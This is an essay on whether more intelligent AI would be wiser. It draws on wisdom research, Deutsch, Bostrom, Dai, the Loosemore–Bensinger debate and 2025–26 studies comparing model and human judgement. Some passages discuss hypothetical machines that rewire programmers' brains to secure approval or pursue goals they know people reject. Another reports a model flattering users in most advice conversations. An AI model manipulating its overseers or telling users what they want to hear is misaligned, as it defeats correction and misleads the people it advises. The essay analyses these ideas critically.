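Grossmann's encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024) defines wisdom as sound judgement in complex situations. Researchers disagreed for decades about what else it involves, and some of them met in 2019 to look for common ground. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020) presents the account they agreed on, which has a moral part and a metacognitive part. The moral part is aiming at more than one's own advantage. The metacognitive part, according to *Wisdom in the digital age*, is knowing the limits of one's knowledge, considering how other people see a situation, and balancing their viewpoints in a way that suits the circumstances. A surgeon with only the metacognitive part might understand exactly how a frail patient feels about an operation and use this to talk her into it for personal gain.

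Knowledge is part of wisdom on most accounts. An early theory, the Berlin model, defined wisdom as expert knowledge about life's important and difficult issues, according to *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*. On that definition, a machine that had read every published memoir would have an advantage. But Grossmann stresses that a wise person also has to apply the knowledge well. Someone may know that grief makes people lash out, and still take it personally when a grieving friend insults him.

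Intelligence is also weakly correlated with wisdom. *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* puts the correlation between measures of the two at about 0.3, so differences in intelligence statistically account for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the differences in wisdom scores. The true link may be stronger, because unreliable tests lower a correlation and wisdom is hard to test. Many questionnaires ask people to rate their own traits, such as humility, and those ratings may be inaccurate. The figure also comes from people, who all grow up among other people and need to get on with them, so it doesn't show what would happen if an engineer increased intelligence alone.

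Grossmann and Brienza report that a person's wisdom varies from day to day at least as much as average wisdom varies between people. King Solomon was famous for his judgements but foolish in his private life. A machine might therefore be wiser than most people are on their bad days, just because it has none, but no wiser than they are at their best.

### A fallible guesser with more memory

The quantum physicist David Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person like any other as far as the limits of its thinking are concerned. He starts from the idea of a universal computer, and his argument goes roughly like this:

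1. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. It can also imitate any physical system, including a brain, so a program can think.
3. People are already "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that anyone could create.
4. An AGI could therefore have more speed and memory than people, but no kind of understanding that they couldn't reach.
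5. Explanations all begin as guesses, which people and machines can only test and criticize.

If this is right, an AGI would make mistakes as people do, and its extra speed and memory wouldn't make it wise. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes an essay in which Deutsch says he proved a version of the second step in the 1980s. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he concludes that AGI must be possible. The view of knowledge in the last step comes from Karl Popper. Deutsch (2019) also relies on it in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, which argues for leaving an AGI free to make its own conjectures.

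The third and fourth steps are the controversial ones. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces a passage from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he denies that parts of reality could be beyond human understanding as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. If people lack only speed and memory, he argues, they can use computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper. When an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked about people who can't do fairly simple tasks, Deutsch answered that if 24% of a population can't do something, the cause is definitely their software rather than their hardware. That claim is very confident, given that he said in the same answer that we don't know enough about the brain.

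The case for universal explainers is mostly an analogy with computers. The analogy breaks down because a universal computer only has to run a program it is given, whereas a thinker has to come up with the explanation. Being able to hold an explanation doesn't guarantee ever thinking of it. Replies to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* add that brains and computers have limited memory, so a limit on how much they can hold can also limit what kinds of things they can understand. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out a language model's arithmetic, but a single token would take her more than 6,000 years, which is too slow for any practical decision.

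The claim that every thinker is fallible is more plausible, but some fallible thinkers err far more often than others, as a chess beginner does compared with a world champion. Deutsch's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AGI would be infallible, but not a reason to expect it to err as often as people do. The argument also implies that a machine could learn whatever the wisest people have learned.

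Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, expects a much wider gap, with a superintelligent AI having options that human concepts don't fit. Since nobody can give an example of something people couldn't think of, he imagines memoirs by humans devoted to ants. In one, the humans breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies because they find killing anteaters so satisfying. The ants cannot understand what a farm is. Deutsch could object that people, unlike ants, can explain things, so the comparison assumes the kind of gap he denies.

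In a later memoir, humans try to work out what ants would want if they could understand human physics. They set up a council to decide, and it has some ants accelerated to nearly the speed of light so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. The council concludes that the ants would probably want this, though its members disagree. The humans are vastly more intelligent than the ants, but they still haven't settled what the ants would want, and they have stranger possibilities to disagree about because of their intelligence.

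### What a machine takes for granted

Two people who reason perfectly can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this as a problem for AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system might learn very efficiently and still never accept some truth because of the assumptions its designers gave it.

Suppose a hospital uses a machine to decide which patients to see first, and the machine gives a probability of zero to the hypothesis that its own instructions contain a mistake. When evidence arrives, a reasoner should update the odds of a hypothesis like this:

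new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

A complaint from a patient's family might be ten times likelier if the instructions are wrong. But ten times zero is zero, so even a million complaints wouldn't change the machine's opinion, and it would have to put every one of them down to something else. If it had started with odds of one in a million, seven independent complaints would have been enough:

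(1 / 1,000,000) × 10⁷ = 10

The odds would then be ten to one that the instructions were wrong, a probability of about 91%. If the seven families were all repeating one newspaper story, their complaints would count as roughly one complaint, and the odds would be only one in 100,000.

The obvious remedy is never to give a hypothesis zero probability unless it contradicts itself. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, because in 1650 Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Designers can follow the rule for every hypothesis they can list, but not for those they haven't thought of. Fred, who believed he had one big ant, gave no probability to having two. But people have this problem too, and a machine whose predictions keep failing could look for a new hypothesis, as a person would. So for questions of fact, bad starting assumptions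 are a serious but avoidable risk.

The argument is stronger for questions on which evidence has little bearing. Suppose one machine starts out convinced that a promise to a dead friend still counts, and another is convinced that it doesn't. An observation that would be ten times more likely if such promises counted is hard to think of. If every observation is equally likely either way, none of them changes the odds, and more evidence will never make the machines agree, however intelligent they become, though an argument might.

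### Training without an answer key

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, recalls that one of his first reactions to the idea of superintelligence was that he could finally get answers to his favourite philosophical problems. He then wondered how to make sure the answers would be correct.

His worry leads to an argument about training. Developers improve a system by rewarding good answers, so they need a way to recognize them. A chess game has a winner, and a proof in Lean either passes the checker or fails. But philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing about free will, or about whether helping many people can justify harming one. If developers can't tell which answers to reward, training may steadily improve a system at everything they can check while its moral and philosophical judgement lags behind. They could reward the answers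 philosophers prefer, but that might only teach the system to impress philosophers. Dai also thinks philosophers underestimate how hard their subject is. He finds them very confident when they propose new solutions to old problems, and rarely willing to attack their own ideas for long.

A defender of wise machines can answer that philosophy has tests, though mostly ones that show an idea is wrong. Wesley Salmon once held that real causal processes differ from mere appearances because they can carry a mark. A scratched car stays scratched as it moves, but its shadow, if bent by a post, straightens after passing it. Salmon gave up this account after Philip Kitcher produced counterexamples. A machine could learn to look for counterexamples in mathematics, where developers can check its work, and then use the same skill in ethics. People may have acquired their talent for philosophy in a similar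 way, since it is hard to see how being right about free will helped their ancestors survive.

Nobody knows how much of the skill would carry over. Counterexamples also tend to rule out some views but leave several others, and a person who has to act must still choose among them. Everyday wisdom does get some feedback from results. A mother who advised her son to leave a safe job can see ten years later how things turned out. But she can't see how they would have turned out otherwise, and she also has no way to check whether an exciting life was worth the lost pension. Dai's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect wisdom to lag behind intelligence, but it doesn't show that wisdom can't improve.

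### Goals that intelligence does not choose

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something wanted for its own sake. For example, the philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Getting better at mathematics wouldn't obviously change what he enjoys.

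This thesis supports a conclusion about wisdom only if wisdom requires good goals. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* defends that premise by arguing that a person could not be wise without any moral grounding. If the thesis and the premise are both true, a machine could become far more intelligent without becoming any wiser. Grossmann and Brienza's 2018 article defines wisdom more narrowly, as covering only reasoning. By that definition, wisdom does not require good goals, so a machine could reason wisely in pursuit of a terrible goal.

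Bostrom's definition of superintelligence seems to rule out a superintelligence that lacks wisdom. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes the definition as an intellect that far outdoes the best people at nearly everything, including "general wisdom." Anything that met this definition would be wise. As with definitions of AGI that include understanding, though, someone would have to check that a machine was wise before calling it superintelligent.

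In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that fears about superintelligence depend on two meanings of "intelligence". To escape human control, an AI would need the kind of general intelligence people have. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. A being with general intelligence can ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. A machine that can't ask this lacks something people have, and we shouldn't assume that one that can will keep a foolish goal.

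Müller and Cannon are right that an AGI, by definition, could think about ethics as well as people can. But a thinker needs some standard for rejecting a goal. People who leave a career because it harms others usually cared about others already. The man in the park could write an excellent essay on why he was wasting his life, then go back to his lawn. Some philosophers would say he can't have fully understood his own essay, because anyone who sees that something is wrong feels at least some pull to stop. If they are right, fully understanding ethics would change a machine's goals a little. But it might not change them enough, just as many people keep drinking too much even though they know they should drink less.

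The orthogonality thesis is also about which machines are possible, and is little help in predicting which ones people will build. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human preferences. A model trained this way is much more likely to have aims close to ordinary human ones, perhaps with too much weight on approval, than a passion for counting grass.

### The machine that understands and does not care

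Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, and Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, had argued about a similar question years earlier. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximize human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore thought such a machine was impossible in practice, because one so confused about human wishes that it could interpret its instructions this way would never have become powerful.

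In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore traces the scenario to what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that a machine will never doubt its conclusions, even if its makers protest. He replies that a machine as intelligent as its makers would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. It should therefore suspect its own reasoning when people scream at the sight of the drip.

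Loosemore also suggests a component that checks a plan with the programmers before the machine acts on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, had objected that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore reasonably asks why it wouldn't check with them before the rewiring, but his answer works only if the machine counts rewiring as a plan it has to check.

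Bensinger replied that the machine might fully understand what people meant and not care. It would know that they didn't want the drip, perhaps better than they could explain it, but this knowledge would be part of its picture of the world and wouldn't set its goal. Similarly, a fraudster understands how badly a widow wants to keep her savings and uses this to get them.

Loosemore and Bensinger therefore need different claims about understanding. Loosemore needs a version of the competence reading in which nothing could become so powerful without understanding human wishes. He also needs the machine to interpret its own goal using that understanding, so that "pleasure" in its instructions means what people mean by it. Bensinger can accept the first claim and needs only the possibility that a system represents people's wishes accurately without being guided by them. The fraudster shows that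 this can happen in a person. A mild example in a machine is a language model that writes a proof of a theorem it would label false if asked neutrally.

Bensinger also thought the problem was worse because programmers have to give the machine a goal while it is still too simple to understand what they mean. Even if they told it to adopt their real values once it was intelligent enough to know them, they would still have to give it some way of recognizing those values. A small error there could persist even after the machine was intelligent enough to notice it.

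Developers of language models work in a different order. The models learn a great deal about human wishes from text before anyone trains them to follow instructions, so that training can draw on what they already represent. The models are also closer to the design Loosemore preferred, in which many weak influences act at once, than to the rigid logical systems he criticized. This makes a catastrophically literal reading of an instruction less likely, but Bensinger's problem remains because developers reward what people approve of, which can differ from what people want.

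Bensinger's machine isn't confused in the sense used here, because it distinguishes what people want from what it is trying to achieve, perhaps more clearly than its programmers did. If such a machine is possible, it could understand people and be less confused than they are but still lack the moral part of wisdom.

### Designs for a wiser machine

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) tried to work out how to build wisdom into a machine. They start from the idea that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve. The values at stake may have no common scale, for example, or a decision may change what the person wants. Sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities.

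People handle such problems with rules of thumb, like "avoid the worst case", and with stories about how events might unfold. These often conflict, so people also need metacognition to manage them. Johnson and colleagues describe a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. Her rules of thumb include both "trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more", and she is wise because she sees which one applies.

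In their account, the functions of metacognition are to get the right information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result makes sense. That last check might have revealed that the health system's advice to wait contradicted the warning signs it had listed for an asthma patient.

Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model in two steps, first to recognize when a situation calls for something like intellectual humility, and then to act accordingly. Ordinary training rewards answers, so it may reward a good answer that a model reached for bad reasons. To test models, they would give them new versions of the social dilemmas that psychologists use with people, and have raters score the reasoning. They admit that no test can replace real-world experience, and they recommend introducing such systems slowly.

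Johnson and colleagues also hope that wiser machines would be more cooperative, since people with wise metacognition show more concern for the common good. This seems too optimistic. Most people already care about others to some extent, so better metacognition may help them act on that concern. A fraudster who is good at seeing other people's viewpoints uses that skill to cheat them. Johnson and colleagues would rather give machines good strategies than settle on the "right" values, which makes sense when people disagree about values. But a strategy such as balancing everyone's interests assumes that everyone's interests count.

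*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that language models lack "governed reasoning" rather than intelligence. It proposes that an agent check whether an action can be undone before it deletes, sends or publishes anything, and consider who else a request affects before it agrees with a user. These are good safeguards, and engineers could build them now. But a machine that stops before an irreversible action still has to judge whether to go ahead, because such an action is sometimes right, as when amputation is the only way to save a patient.

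Measuring wisdom is also at an early stage. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) describes a system that scores each decision separately for wisdom and certainty, based on what 100 people said as they thought aloud about pictures of moral dilemmas. Separate scores are useful because a tentative answer may be wiser than a confident one. The wisdom score is based on five components, and its accuracy depends on whether those are the right ones.

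### Comparing people's judgement with that of models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare people and models directly, and models tend to score higher in those that collect ratings of advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked models' advice on everyday well-being above the most popular replies on the forum Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. But human advice could compete after some unobtrusive editing, so part of the models' advantage was probably in the writing. GPT-4o also did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so progress on other tests had evidently not made the newer model a better adviser in these experts' view.

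*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both what people did with advice and what they thought of it. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided beforehand how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it. Participants rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations. A difference of that size would put the average AI conversation above about four-fifths of the human ones.

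The ratings made no detectable difference to donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The human advisers were also a weak comparison, since they were strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525.

The most revealing result is that the AI recommended giving much less to charity in conversation than when the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money. Asked directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The model may have taken each person's circumstances into account, as a wise adviser should,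 or it may have told people what they wanted to hear. The ratings can't show which, because people also rated advisers as less manipulative when they saw them as more sycophantic. Such ratings are good evidence of whether people like and trust an adviser, but weak evidence of whether the adviser is wise.

Other researchers look at how judgements fit together instead of using ratings. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared 54 models with people who had taken part in organized discussions of public issues. They used an index that is high when people who agree about the relevant considerations also agree, to a similar degree, about what to do. People averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18, and the latest reasoning models did no better as a group than the others. The people had an advantage because they had just discussed the issue with others, so the study doesn't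 show how the models compare with someone answering without preparation. But it is some evidence that gains in problem-solving don't automatically improve this kind of judgement.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations of six moral dilemmas on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to following universal principles at stage 6. The models' average scores were high for every dilemma, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for one about a runaway trolley, whereas people's scores usually vary more between dilemmas. The paper concludes that the models have a fixed style of moral talk and aren't reasoning about the cases at all. That conclusion is too strong, because two explanations can appeal to the same kind of principle and still deal with quite different facts. But a high score isn't evidence of wisdom either. *Intelligence and Moral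 Development* points out that practical wisdom includes noticing what matters in a particular situation and carrying out the best response, and Kohlberg's scale measures only the type of justification given.

Models do better on tasks that have a right answer. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), they matched or beat people at sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. But unlike most people, they consistently failed to adjust for risk. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out whether the advice or decisions improved their lives.

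### Decisions that should stay with people

Joseph Weizenbaum thought there were decisions that nobody should give to a computer. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist, and was horrified that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that the computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought a computer shouldn't make a judge's decisions even if it could reach the same ones.

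Weizenbaum argued that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument would no longer apply if someone built a machine and could show that it was wise. But he also held that judges and therapists draw on having lived a human life, with a childhood, a body and the knowledge that they will die. A computer has no such life, so he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human problems, however great it became.

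The main difficulty with this view is that the mistakes of human judges and doctors harm other people. If a machine proved better at recognizing which patients were in danger, more patients would die if people kept the task, and it would be hard to justify those deaths to the families on the grounds that the doctor had a human childhood. Weizenbaum's argument is much more convincing where there is no correct answer to check a decision against. A machine might predict better than anyone whether a frail patient would regret an operation, but it still shouldn't decide for her. Her surgeon shouldn't either, because it is her life, so the difference between people and computers hardly matters in this case.

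A criminal sentence is a better example for Weizenbaum, because somebody other than the defendant has to decide it. A judge can be as biased as any machine, and the reasons she gives may not be her real ones. But she belongs to the community in whose name she punishes, and she could be tried under the same laws. A machine could give the same sentence for the same stated reasons without being subject to those laws.
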